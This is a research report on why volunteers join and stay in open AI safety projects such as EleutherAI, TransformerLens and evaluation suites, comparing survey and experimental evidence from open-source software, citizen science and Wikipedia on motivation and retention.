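# Sustaining volunteer effort in open AI safety research communities

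## The volunteers and the projects they work on

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Companies, universities and government institutes employ many of the people who do it. Others volunteer in public, on code repositories, forums and chat servers that outsiders can join. They write tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, debate proposals, build tests and look for failures. Paid researchers use some of what they produce.

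In this report, a volunteer is a contributor who receives no wage, stipend or contract fee for the work. Few studies deal with AI safety volunteers directly. Most of the evidence on why unpaid contributors keep contributing comes from open-source software, Wikipedia, and citizen science, in which members of the public help collect or sort research data. How well this evidence applies to AI safety volunteers depends on what they do, which varies considerably between settings.

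### Four kinds of work

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, to try to work out the procedures it has learned. TransformerLens is an open-source library for this work. It lets researchers load any of more than 9,000 open models, record a model's internal signals while it processes a text, and then delete or alter some of those signals to see what changes. Neel Nanda, frustrated with the free tools then available, wrote it after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it.

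A TransformerLens volunteer might work on adding support for a model that the library cannot yet load. The volunteer first writes an adapter, which is code that matches each part of the new model to the library's standard names. The project's *Contributing* guide describes this as mostly bookkeeping. The volunteer then writes documentation, along with tests that preferably use very small models because the project's automatic checks run on ordinary processors. Finally, the volunteer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, must review the change before it is added.

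Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Researchers post technical arguments about this problem on the Alignment Forum website, and others answer them. According to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, somebody usually proposes a broad strategy and others look for a counterexample. Sometimes the proposal can be repaired, but often the objection is serious enough that the idea loses its appeal. So a volunteer may spend the week reading one long post, constructing a case in which the proposal fails, and defending that case in the comments. Volunteers can also make tutorials, guides and workshops. *Which evals resources would be good*, a post on the forum, lists ones that are missing and calls for people to make them.

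An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, usually with a set of questions or tasks and code that scores the answers. An evaluation suite gathers many evaluations so that researchers can run them all in the same way. A newcomer to the LM Evaluation Harness, a suite that began at the volunteer collective EleutherAI, might pick a task from the list of good first issues, read the paper that introduced the evaluation, and write a version that the suite can run. The newcomer then runs it on a publicly available model and posts the score next to the published one. If the scores differ, somebody has to find out why. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that scores differ fairly often at Inspect Evals, another suite with many volunteer contributors, because the papers leave out settings that affect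 the result.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its makers can find its weaknesses. Community red-teaming opens this work to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024 as part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Participants worked by writing prompts, which took persistence but no coding. The organisers drew the team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers, but most people who take part in such events have no project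 to continue afterwards.

### EleutherAI in its volunteer years

EleutherAI is the best-documented volunteer community in the field. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it as a Discord server in July 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had just announced and kept closed. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

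*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a research community whose server anyone could join. It had no formal membership, and people belonged by saying so and taking part. All channels were open to everyone except a few private ones for administration and moderation. Members held nearly all their discussions in writing, so newcomers could search a project's whole history and people on the other side of the world could answer overnight.

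An EleutherAI project started when a member ran a few experiments alone to explore a question, often one prompted by a newly published result. If others took an interest, that member recruited helpers from the server. Once the plan was clear enough, the group could ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing power and perhaps its own channel. People outside the project read these channels as a kind of newsletter and sometimes helped fix a problem. Members announced finished projects to the whole server.

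Donors supplied the computing power. According to EleutherAI's account of its first year, the group began on Google chips that Leahy could already use through a research programme. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply processors without charge. In return it asked for prominent public thanks, a smaller version of the eventual model, and free publication of its weights. By early 2022 members had released a series of language models and an 800-gigabyte collection of training text called the Pile.

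Much of the work behind this was dull. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and cleaning data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started by reading without posting, and within about five months was helping with the code for the largest model, writing papers and maintaining the website. Phang and colleagues mention people with little computing background who led projects within weeks, though they call this evidence anecdotal. All of it comes from members who stayed and were pleased with how things had gone.

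Phang and colleagues also describe the drawbacks. Some members who began with enthusiasm drifted away, or finished their work late or not at all. Outsiders could take an idea from an open channel and publish it without attribution. Phang and colleagues judged that risk acceptable for the sake of openness, but said that encouraging and rewarding good contributions was crucial to the group's future. EleutherAI has since become an incorporated nonprofit and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The server is still public, but the organisers ask people who are just learning about AI research mainly to observe.

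### Who counts as a volunteer

Scholars disagree about who counts as a volunteer. Cnaan, Handy and Wadsworth, in *Defining who is a volunteer*, compared eleven widely used definitions and found four dimensions common to most of them: free choice, remuneration, structure and intended beneficiaries. Definitions can apply each dimension strictly, which leaves only "pure" volunteers, or broadly. In later work, *Public Perception of "Who is a Volunteer"*, Handy, Cnaan and colleagues proposed that the public judges by net cost, meaning what the work costs a person minus what they get out of it. In their example, a pensioner who cares about literacy and an accountant charged with embezzlement who wants to avoid prosecution each shelve library books for 100 hours. The library gains the same from both, but few people would call them equally volunteers.

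This report defines volunteers by pay alone and applies that criterion strictly. Pay is easier to establish than motive, and studying how money affects unpaid effort requires a clear line between paid and unpaid work. Applying that line still takes some care.

A student who joins a project hoping for a first paper is a volunteer because she is not paid for the work, even if the paper would make up for some of what she gives up. Labour statisticians might class her differently, because the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS) puts unpaid work done to gain workplace experience or skills in a separate category, unpaid trainee work. ESCWA's *Volunteer work*, a glossary entry from the UN commission for Western Asia, excludes unpaid work that a course requires. This exclusion matters because a student who must contribute to pass will probably stop when the course ends, whatever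 the project's maintainers do. A doctoral student on a stipend is a volunteer only if the stipend does not cover the work.

Employees who contribute to a project during working hours are volunteers only for the work they do in their unpaid time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect, its open-source toolkit for running evaluations. They include staff of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models and builds its own platform on Inspect. The figure therefore measures interest in the toolkit rather than volunteering.

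The definition excludes fellows on stipends, although official statistics may count them as volunteers. According to *19th ICLS Resolution on Statistics of Work, employment and labour underutilization* (Hunter, 2016), volunteers may receive a small stipend if it is below one third of local market wages. Young researchers live on small stipends, and counting them as volunteers would hide the change that a grant makes.

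People who compete for prizes or bounties are hard to classify as volunteers or paid workers. The 2026 round of the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, organised by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries work through seven challenges. Prizes went to the top three in English and the best from each country in the regional languages. The participants count as volunteers because most could expect no prize, and the prizes rewarded rank rather than hours worked. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, offered bounties for findings that showed an evaluation to be incomplete or wrong. A bounty is close to a contract fee for one finding, so anyone who collects one has done paid work, while anyone who searches without success has probably unintentionally volunteered.

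### The onion model

Volunteers do not contribute equally. The standard model of this comes from open-source software. *Evolution Patterns of Open-Source Software Systems and Communities* (Nakakoji, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2002) describes a project as a set of rings with eight roles, from passive users on the outside, through people who read the code, report bugs or fix them, to occasional and then regular developers, core members and a project leader. People nearer the centre have more influence, which they earn by contributing. *The social structure of Free and Open Source software development* (Crowston and Howison) reduces the rings to four: core developers, co-developers who submit fixes, active users who report problems, and passive users.

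Participation can be very uneven. Nakakoji and colleagues estimate that about 99% of the people who use Apache, the web server software, are passive users. Crowston and Howison cite a study of the same project in which about 15 developers wrote more than 80% of the code for new functions. Bug reporting was spread much more widely, with the 15 most active reporters submitting only 5% of the reports.

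The onion model is also a theory of how people move from the edge of a project to its core. A passive user becomes curious, reads the code, fixes something, fixes more, and eventually joins the core. Nakakoji and colleagues called this path idealised and noted that many people stop partway, but they thought a project's survival depended on somebody completing it. They gave GIMP, a free image editor, as a warning. One of its two creators estimated that the pair had written at least 95% of it, and when they left college for jobs, the program sat unfinished for more than a year, until a new community formed.

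The onion model has held up better as a description of how much each person contributes than as a description of careers. Jergensen, Sarma and Wagstrom (2011), in *The Onion Patch*, followed contributors through six related projects in GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, and found little evidence that people took the pure onion path. About 82% of members took part only through technical channels, skipping the mailing-list discussion where newcomers supposedly start. Longer service did not bring people closer to the centre of the code, and very experienced developers tended to move away from writing it. *CROSS* (2024), which offers an alternative model, adds that the onion shows the state of a community but not an individual's path through it, and that some occasional volunteers do not want a more central role.

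All of this evidence comes from software projects, but EleutherAI's history is consistent with both parts of it. Hallahan's progress from silent reader to core contributor followed the onion path almost exactly. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, became involved because machine learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated writing it. Many other members came for the conversation and never joined a project, so it would be a mistake to count them as volunteers who failed to advance.

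### Where safety work differs

A programmer can contribute to most open-source software with a laptop, but research on large AI models often needs far more. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* criticises the concentration of computing power, infrastructure and specialised knowledge in a handful of corporations and universities. In 2021 EleutherAI's members had code ready for a model the size of GPT-3 but had to wait for hardware during a global chip shortage. Cost also limits smaller jobs. Abbas and colleagues ask contributors to check a new test on its full set of questions where they can, but contributors often have to use a random sample, capped at $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Such samples are noisy and may miss rare cases that matter.

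Interpretability is a partial exception. In his note on TransformerLens, Nanda tells newcomers that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. EleutherAI's researchers thought their own advantage lay in studying larger models, which more closely resemble the ones companies deploy. A volunteer without sponsors can therefore do useful work in interpretability, but has fewer projects to choose from.

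The second difference is openness. Open-source projects recruit, teach and catch errors through public discussion, but some safety findings are dangerous to discuss in public. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that people could use evaluation tools to make a system better at harmful tasks. Secrecy also keeps tests useful, because a published test loses value once its questions leak into the data companies use to train new models. EleutherAI's leaders said they would check whether each project, including those meant to help with alignment, might raise the overall risk from AI. But Phang and colleagues conceded that nobody could vet every conversation on an open server, and that they relied on members' sense of responsibility. People who find security flaws in ordinary software also often report them privately until a fix is ready, though a dangerous capability, unlike most such flaws, may have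 no fix.

Many of these volunteers also feel a sense of urgency, because they believe that advanced AI could soon kill a great many people, possibly everyone. *Volunteer projects* (2026), a list on the website AISafety.com, includes an initiative to ensure that humanity "survives this decade" and a guide to living frugally so that people can work on AI safety without a day job. In March 2026, 14 of the list's 34 projects still needed an owner and another three had paused. Ideas for urgent projects are evidently easier to find than people to run them. Even one of the active projects, a dataset of alignment writing that other projects draw on, needed a new maintainer.

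Finally, some volunteers hope for a job in the field. One programmer, asking for funding on Manifund's *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect* page, listed improving the toolkit, testing a personal fit for evaluation work and building "career capital" as goals. Shivanshu Purohit credited friends made at EleutherAI with a first stable job. All of EleutherAI's founders eventually left to do alignment research full time at OpenAI and at Conjecture, a safety company. Such departures can leave a project as short of people as GIMP was when its creators graduated, even though they aren't a sign of burnout, the lasting exhaustion that drives some volunteers out. It is unclear how common the hope for a job is, because the evidence is a handful of individual cases, and people who got jobs are more likely to tell their stories.

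## Why people volunteer and why they continue

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens because the free interpretability tools of the time frustrated him, but that does not explain why other people maintain the library now. A volunteer may start contributing because a program lacks a feature she needs, and continue because she likes the people who reviewed her code. If those people stop replying, she may leave even though she still needs the program.

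### Self-determination theory

Much of the research on volunteers' motives builds on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They distinguish intrinsic motivation, doing something because the activity itself is satisfying, from extrinsic motivation, doing it to get something else. A programmer who works out how a model adds two numbers has an intrinsic motive if they do it for fun and an extrinsic one if they do it for a line on a CV.

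Deci and Ryan also argue that people stay motivated of their own accord when an activity meets three needs: autonomy, the sense of acting by choice; competence, the sense of being able to do the work and improving at it; and relatedness, the sense of belonging with other people and mattering to them. A contributor who picks an evaluation from a list because it interests her has autonomy, but she has less if a maintainer presses her into fixing other people's bugs. Her sense of competence grows when her first pull request passes its tests, but she may lose it if she waits three months for a review. Relatedness can come from a busy chat server, which EleutherAI had from the beginning.

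People can also internalise an extrinsic goal, meaning they make it their own. A volunteer may find it tedious to compare a model's score with the published one, but do it anyway because he thinks unreliable safety tests are dangerous. His motive is extrinsic because his satisfaction comes from the result, but nobody is pushing him. Another volunteer who does the same job out of guilt has only partly internalised the goal, and Deci and Ryan would expect her to stop sooner. A cause as grave as AI safety can easily produce both kinds of volunteer, and a maintainer could not tell them apart from their pull requests.

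### Starting and continuing in open source

In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues surveyed 242 contributors to open-source software in June and July 2020, most of whom they reached through social media and personal contacts. About 61% received no money for their contributions, and the median respondent spent five hours a week on them. Respondents first answered two open questions, about what had motivated them to start and why they continued, and then saw a list of 21 possible reasons to agree or disagree with. The researchers sorted the answers to the open questions into categories, and a respondent could give more than one reason.

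| Motive, in respondents' own words | Named as a reason to start | Named as a reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Own use (needing the software) | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Altruism (helping others) | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Ideology (belief in free or open software) | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Reciprocity (giving something back) | 12.9% | 18.0% |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Enjoyment | 9.2% | 18.9% |
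| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Career | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Belonging | 3.2% | 8.8% |

The most common reason to start contributing was needing the software oneself, but that reason tends to disappear once the bug is fixed. Enjoyment rose most between starting and continuing, from 9% to 19%, and altruism rose nearly as much. Belonging almost tripled from only 3%, presumably because few people know the other contributors when they join.

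Individual contributors' reasons changed too, not just the totals. Of those who had started because they needed the software, about a fifth each named altruism and learning as reasons to continue, and nearly as many named fun. The changes also depended on experience. Among the 65 respondents with at least 15 years in open source, 10 had started out of altruism and 22 continued because of it. Among the 63 with three years or less, the number naming altruism hardly changed, while enjoyment rose from 6 to 19 and career from 4 to 12. A project that appeals only to the wish to help will therefore mainly reach its most experienced contributors.

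This may not be an accurate history of anyone's motives, for two reasons. Respondents answered both questions on the same day, so their reasons for starting are memories, some of them more than 15 years old. And people who had tried open source for a month and given up were unlikely to see the survey or answer it. Veterans may name altruism more often either because contributors become more altruistic or because the less altruistic ones left.

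The wording of the question also makes a large difference, because most people will agree with a sensible reason when someone suggests it. When shown the list, 67% of respondents agreed that they contributed partly to improve their career opportunities, but only 7% had mentioned their careers unprompted as a reason to continue.

### Galaxies and butterflies

Evidence from citizen science gives more weight to the cause as a motive. Volunteers at Galaxy Zoo classify the shapes of galaxies in telescope images on a website. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) analysed 10,992 responses to a survey that asked these volunteers to rate twelve possible motives from 1 to 7 and then choose the most important. Nearly 40% chose contributing to original scientific research. The next most common choice was an interest in astronomy, at 12%, while 3% chose fun and 2% chose learning. Only 16 people chose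 meeting others with similar interests.

This is a strong result, but it also depends on how the question was asked. Contributing to research came out ahead only when respondents had to pick one motive. When they rated each motive separately, a general interest in science scored higher on average (6.2, against 5.9 for contributing). Raddick and colleagues put the response rate at about 6%, which they treat as a lower limit, and most respondents had been promised early access to the next version of the site, which would mainly attract keen volunteers. The survey also grouped people who had classified galaxies once with people who had classified thousands. It is therefore good evidence of what engaged volunteers care about, but poor evidence that these motives keep them volunteering.

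*Motivations Affecting Initial and Long-Term Participation in Citizen Science Projects* (Rotman, Hammock and colleagues, 2014) compares why people join projects with why they stay. It draws on interviews with 33 volunteers and 11 professional scientists in ecology projects in the United States, India and Costa Rica. Most interviewees approved of citizen science but took part only if a project also had some personal value for them. One American butterfly photographer went where the scientists asked only if the trip would also produce the pictures he wanted. The finding agrees with *Dynamic changes in motivation in collaborative citizen-science projects* (Rotman, Preece and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper by much the same team. The exception was Costa Rica, where a sense of duty towards nature, encouraged by schools and national pride, brought people in from the start.

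Staying depended much more on other people. Long-term volunteers talked about trust between themselves and the scientists, goals that everyone had discussed, training, and some acknowledgement of their work. Several also came to care about conservation, or about teaching local communities, but only after taking part showed them what the work could do. Rotman and colleagues conclude that long-term participation will not occur without a motive that goes beyond the self. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 44 interviews with people whom the researchers chose for their relevance or found by referral. But the sequence they describe is plausible, and it resembles the shift in Gerosa and colleagues' survey from contributing for one's own use to contributing out of altruism.

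### Intending to continue and continuing

Volunteers who say they intend to continue may not do so. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 earlier studies of open source and related projects to test how strongly motives are associated with stated intention to continue and with effort, two outcomes that researchers often treat as one. The original studies measured effort by hours, self-ratings or counts of contributions on the platform. The main analysis covered 9,632 people.

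Every motive correlated at least as strongly with the intention to continue as with effort, and the gap was wide for altruism, belonging and enjoyment. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, altruism correlated 0.53 with intention and 0.21 with effort. Squaring these figures shows that altruism was associated with about 28% of the variation between people in intention and 4% in effort. Belonging correlated 0.53 with intention and 0.28 with effort, and enjoyment 0.40 and 0.24. Career and skill-building correlated weakly with both, at 0.22 and 0.11.

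Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest two explanations. Employers set aside hours for the developers they pay, while volunteers have to find time after work. People may also overstate motives that make them look good. Consistent with the second explanation, intrinsic motives (enjoyment, belonging and altruism) correlated 0.25 with self-reported effort but only 0.17 with the effort that platforms recorded. Extrinsic motives correlated 0.28 with both.

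The comparison between intrinsic and extrinsic motives is less certain than the other findings because it relies partly on one dissertation with an implausibly high correlation of 0.89 between altruism and intention. Without that figure, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Most of the original studies were also one-off surveys, so a correlation between belonging and effort may mean that contributing makes people feel they belong. Even so, maintainers should probably not plan a release around people's stated intentions to help more. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend small, well-defined tasks and clear guidance for newcomers, which make it easier for people to act on their intentions.

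### What contributors to open AI projects say

No published survey seems to cover why people volunteer for interpretability tools or write on alignment forums. The nearest evidence comes from projects that build open language models, much of it from the people who run them.

Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI's members took part because they wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 to be open to public study, so that companies could not hide its dangers. This is the organisers' account, and individual members had their own reasons. Laurence Golding, for example, joined out of boredom. The programmer who sought funding on Manifund to work on Inspect had three goals, including career capital, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

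The closest thing to a survey of why people volunteer for alignment work comes from OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 people wrote, rated and ranked conversations that researchers could use to train a chatbot. Alignment here meant getting a model to give helpful and acceptable answers, a more modest aim than most writers on the Alignment Forum have in mind. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, announced on the project's Discord server, that 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. Their motives varied widely. About 96% were glad that they had contributed, but only 62% agreed that the tasks were enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. At least a third were therefore glad to have done work that they did not particularly enjoy. Their belief in open AI may explain this, but so may the project's points,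 levels and leaderboards. It was the first community project for 111 of the 270, so many of them had little to compare it with.

Even less evidence exists about the volunteers in the BigScience workshop, who built the multilingual model BLOOM. According to *BigScience* (2022), over 1,200 people registered and the organisers could trace direct contributions from 365 of them. Twenty-four answered the closing survey, and they rated the project very highly. The views of the other 341 traceable contributors are unknown, as are those of the 800 or more people who registered but had no traceable contributions.

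Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including EleutherAI. They sorted the motives into social ones, such as widening access to AI, economic ones, such as sharing costs, and technical ones, such as advancing open science. Many of these are reasons for an organisation to run a project rather than for a person to volunteer. An organiser of Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, found that speakers of languages with little training data were especially keen to help because they had seen language models leave their languages out. These volunteers believed in a cause and also stood to benefit from it, much like programmers who fix software they use.

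Nonlinear's *What is it like doing AI safety work* reports interviews with career AI safety researchers about what they do all day and what they like most and least about it. The author warns that the interviewees are not a random sample and that readers should consider survivorship bias, the error of judging an activity by the people still doing it, and this warning applies to nearly everything in this field.

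### Whether belief in the cause is enough

The belief that advanced AI could kill everyone is enough to keep volunteers contributing only if they join because of it, continue to hold it, turn it into hours of work, and need nothing else. Thanks and good company may also matter, even though they seem trivial compared with human extinction.

There is fairly good evidence that some people join because of a cause. It was the main motive for two in five Galaxy Zoo respondents, and EleutherAI's organisers put it first. It was a minority motive in open source, and the ecology volunteers mostly wanted something for themselves as well. The cause may well matter more in AI safety, because the stakes are much higher than those of an open-source text editor, but nobody has measured how many of its volunteers join for that reason.

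Contributors probably keep their belief in open source. When Gerosa and colleagues showed people a list of reasons, 80% agreed that they contributed because source code should be open. But when asked earlier, in their own words, why they continued, only 9% had named ideology of any kind, compared with 13% who said it had got them started. It seems that contributors can hold a belief for years without it being what prompts them to contribute.

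Volunteering most often breaks down between believing in a project and spending time on it, even though the belief may be sincere. Altruism had the largest gap between intention and effort of any motive that Omidmand and Nosratabadi examined. Linåker and colleagues report that SpeakLeash, a foundation that builds open models with its community, has more than 3,500 passive members on Discord and 100 active ones. An Indian volunteer told Rotman and colleagues that logging a record was a pleasure if it took seconds or minutes, but that an hour or two was too much.

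This evidence has a gap, because altruism in these studies means wanting to help other people or a shared project, which isn't the same as believing that the world is in danger. Omidmand and Nosratabadi left out ideology, the motive closest to that belief, because few studies report it and those that do define it differently. Fear of extinction might therefore keep people volunteering through busy weeks when ordinary altruism would not, but the history of volunteer projects gives no particular reason to expect this.

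Surveys of current volunteers cannot test the remaining assumption, that believers need nothing else to keep them volunteering. Suppose that 1,000 people join a project and 900 of them believe strongly in its cause. A year later 100 remain, 90 of them believers. That 90% loss is within the range that Rotman and colleagues' interviewees estimated (80 to 95%). A survey would show that 90% of active volunteers believe in the cause, and the organisers might well conclude that belief sustains them. But 810 of the 900 people who left also believed in it. In this invented case belief made no difference, because believers and non-believers stayed at the same rate of one in ten.

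Surveys of people who stayed can still show that a particular motive isn't necessary. Most Galaxy Zoo respondents chose something other than contributing to science as their main reason for taking part, such as the beauty of the galaxies, and they were still involved enough to answer. Similarly, a volunteer who likes taking neural networks apart can be useful to AI safety for years without worrying much about extinction.

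Strong belief in the cause may even shorten a volunteer's stay in a particular project. For people who care about making AI safe, a code library is only one way to serve that aim. If a paid research job would do more good, they have good reason to take it, as EleutherAI's founders did, and the field as a whole loses nothing. Someone who enjoys the code and the people they work with may stay.

With fairly little effort, a project such as Inspect Evals could learn a good deal about why people volunteer and why they continue. It could ask contributors for their reasons when they open their first pull request, then check the public record a year later to see who is still contributing. Asking at the start would mean the data included people who later left.

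## How long volunteers stay, and what has lengthened their stay

The public record can show who is still contributing a year after a first pull request, but the answer depends on how "still contributing" is defined. For example, a volunteer may have fixed a single typo in month eleven, or may have answered questions on the chat server all year without touching the code.

### Measuring retention

Retention is the share of contributors still active after a stated time. To calculate it, a project has to choose who counts as having joined, what counts as activity, and when to measure it. Suppose 100 people join a project's server in January, 20 of them open a pull request that month, and 5 of those 20 open another the following January. One-year retention is 25% if the project counts people from their first pull request and 5% if it counts them from joining the server. Both figures are correct,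 so comparing retention between projects that count differently will probably lead to the wrong conclusion.

Recent arrivals also complicate the measurement, because someone who joined in October cannot have stayed a year by December. Researchers often handle this with the Kaplan-Meier method, which comes from medicine. For each month after joining, they take the people who were still active when it began and who joined early enough to be tracked through it, calculate the share who stayed, and multiply the monthly shares together. If half of all newcomers stay through their first month and 80% of the remainder stay through their second, two-month retention is 40%. Someone who joined five weeks ago still counts toward the first-month figure.

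Few maintainers see numbers like these. Feng, Kimura and colleagues (2025) interviewed six managers of open-source communities for *Addressing OSS Community Managers' Challenges in Contributor Retention*, and checked the answers against earlier publications and a survey of 13 more managers. They concluded that existing dashboards mostly report a fall in activity after it has happened, and that statistical models that might predict a fall are still confined to research papers. One industry initiative defines more than 50 measures of a project's health, and managers often cannot tell which of them to act on.

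A project can also last without keeping anyone for very long. TransformerLens has continued since Neel Nanda stopped maintaining it, and EleutherAI has continued since all three of its founders left. Such a project needs a steady supply of people who stay long enough to learn the work and pass it on. That supply can shrink, as it did at English Wikipedia, whose community grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007 and then began to decline. Researchers linked the decline to experienced editors rejecting more and more newcomers' well-meant edits, after which the newcomers left, according to *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023). A later study of 740 other wikis found a similar pattern.

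### How unevenly people contribute

The best figures on unequal participation in citizen science come from *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni's study of Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo. It covers the first 180 days of each of the seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010. Volunteers' tasks included looking for planets, transcribing the logbooks of old ships and marking up images of the Moon. The projects had 100,386 participants, counting people once for each project they joined. The volunteers gave 129,540 hours, which would have cost about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that American undergraduate research assistants typically earned.

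On average, only 27% of participants in seven Zooniverse projects came back on a second day, with a range from 17% to 40%. The most active tenth did 79% of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody contributes the same amount and close to 1 when one person does everything, averaged 0.85. That is higher than the 0.75 to 0.79 that Sauermann and Franzoni cite for open-source software, and lower than the figure of at least 0.92 they cite for Wikipedia.

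The top contributors stood out mainly because they worked more hours, not because they were especially gifted. They took 14% less time per item than everyone else, but they were usually no faster on their first day and sped up over later visits. Even regular participants came back less often over time. Those active on at least seven days waited an average of about five days between their first and second visits, and more than eight between their sixth and seventh.

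Because so few people came back, the projects depended on recruitment. People who joined in a project's first week made up 22% of its participants and contributed 33% of its hours over the six months, but their effort fell quickly and later arrivals did not make up for it. Activity jumped when organisers sent emails or the press covered a project, as when *Time* magazine featured Planet Hunters in April 2011, and then fell again.

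Zooniverse can handle this turnover because one-time volunteers take very little work to support. Volunteers start after a short tutorial, and several people look at each image, so nobody has to check an individual's answers. The 73% of participants who came on only one day did 15% of the work. On an interpretability library or an evaluation suite, by contrast, a maintainer has to read every pull request, and reviewing a newcomer's first one can easily take longer than it would have taken the maintainer to write the code. Such a project may not benefit from newcomers until they come back.

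### Dabblers and drop-outs

A volunteer who has been silent for six weeks may be a drop-out, who will not return, or may be between visits, and on any given day the records look the same in both cases. Alexandra Eveleigh and colleagues, who studied the Zooniverse project Old Weather, called the second kind of volunteer a dabbler, someone with a weak tie to the project who contributes in occasional short bursts.

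In *Improving Productivity in Citizen Science through Controlled Intervention*, Segal, Simpson and colleagues asked 3,000 randomly chosen Zooniverse users about their habits and received 257 replies. Of these respondents, 38% agreed that they sometimes stopped volunteering for a while and then resumed. When asked what had made them stop, 66% named work, family, lack of time, other hobbies or distraction. Some had forgotten about the site, and one wrote, "I need to be nudged". The researchers contacted only people who had logged in during the previous three months, so the survey probably reached more occasional volunteers than people who had quit.

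The survey also found a reason for leaving that is unrelated to time. About 82% of respondents had worried about classifying things wrongly, and about a quarter of those said they had given up on a project or on the whole site as a result. On Zooniverse this fear is mostly misplaced, because the scientists combine many people's answers and one mistake makes little difference. A maintainer of an evaluation suite could not honestly reassure volunteers in the same way, because a wrong answer key can distort every score the test produces, but can tell them that somebody will check their work before it is added.

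If a project counts anyone who has been silent for 30 days as lost, it will wrongly include many dabblers and may then try to fix a retention problem it does not have. Someone who repairs one bug a year for five years is a useful contributor. That person mainly needs to be able to come back without relearning everything, which requires up-to-date documentation and tests that still run.

### What a longer stay is worth

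Retention can have a large effect on a community's size. In a hypothetical project, 20 people join every month, of whom 90% stay one month and 10% stay twelve. The mean stay is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 months. When arrivals are steady, the number of people active at any time is the number who join each month multiplied by the mean stay in months, so the project has 20 × 2.1 = 42 active volunteers.

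The maintainers would like about 64. They can try to double the share of newcomers who stay for a year, or they can recruit.

| | Newcomers a month | Share who stay a year | Mean stay (months) | Active at any time | Of whom year-long volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 20 | 10% | 2.1 | 42 | 24 |
| Keep more | 20 | 20% | 3.2 | 64 | 48 |
| Recruit more | 30 | 10% | 2.1 | 63 | 36 |

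Recruiting 50% more newcomers gets the project to almost the same size as doubling the share who stay. But if each newcomer takes three hours of a mentor's time, mentoring rises from 60 hours a month to 90. Recruitment also leaves 36 experienced people to do that mentoring instead of 48. So anything that would double the share who stay is worth doing if it takes mentors less than 30 hours a month.

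Real stays vary more than the two lengths in the example, and a project that recruits harder will probably attract less keen people. More importantly, the example assumes that a project can double its retention if it tries. There is a fair amount of experimental evidence on whether this is possible, most of it from Wikipedia.

### Trials on Wikipedia

The Teahouse is a forum on English Wikipedia where new editors can ask questions and experienced ones answer politely and quickly. A program picks out people who have recently started editing in apparent good faith and leaves an invitation on their user pages.

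Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, found that newcomers invited to the Teahouse, a Wikipedia help forum, stayed at a higher rate than those who were not invited. The effect held for newcomers who had edited a little and for those who had edited a lot, and over both short and long periods. Their controlled experiment compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not the invited people ever visited. Earlier research had compared invited newcomers who visited with invited newcomers who did not, which is a poor comparison because people who accept such an invitation are probably keener to begin with.

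Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), the project's own research page, gives preliminary results from a controlled study. On 71 days between October 2014 and January 2015, the researchers gathered 14,766 people who had registered within the past 48 hours, made at least five edits and received no serious warnings. They set aside a random 50 each day as controls. After screening, 11,674 people were invited to the Teahouse and 3,092 were not. Invited people were over 10% more likely both to make at least one edit three to four weeks later and to make at least five edits between two and six months later.

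This 10% increase is relative, so if 10% of uninvited newcomers were still editing later, about 11% of invited ones would be. In the invented example above, raising the share of year-long volunteers from 10% to 11% would increase the number of active people from 42 to 44. Recruiting one more newcomer a month would have the same effect.

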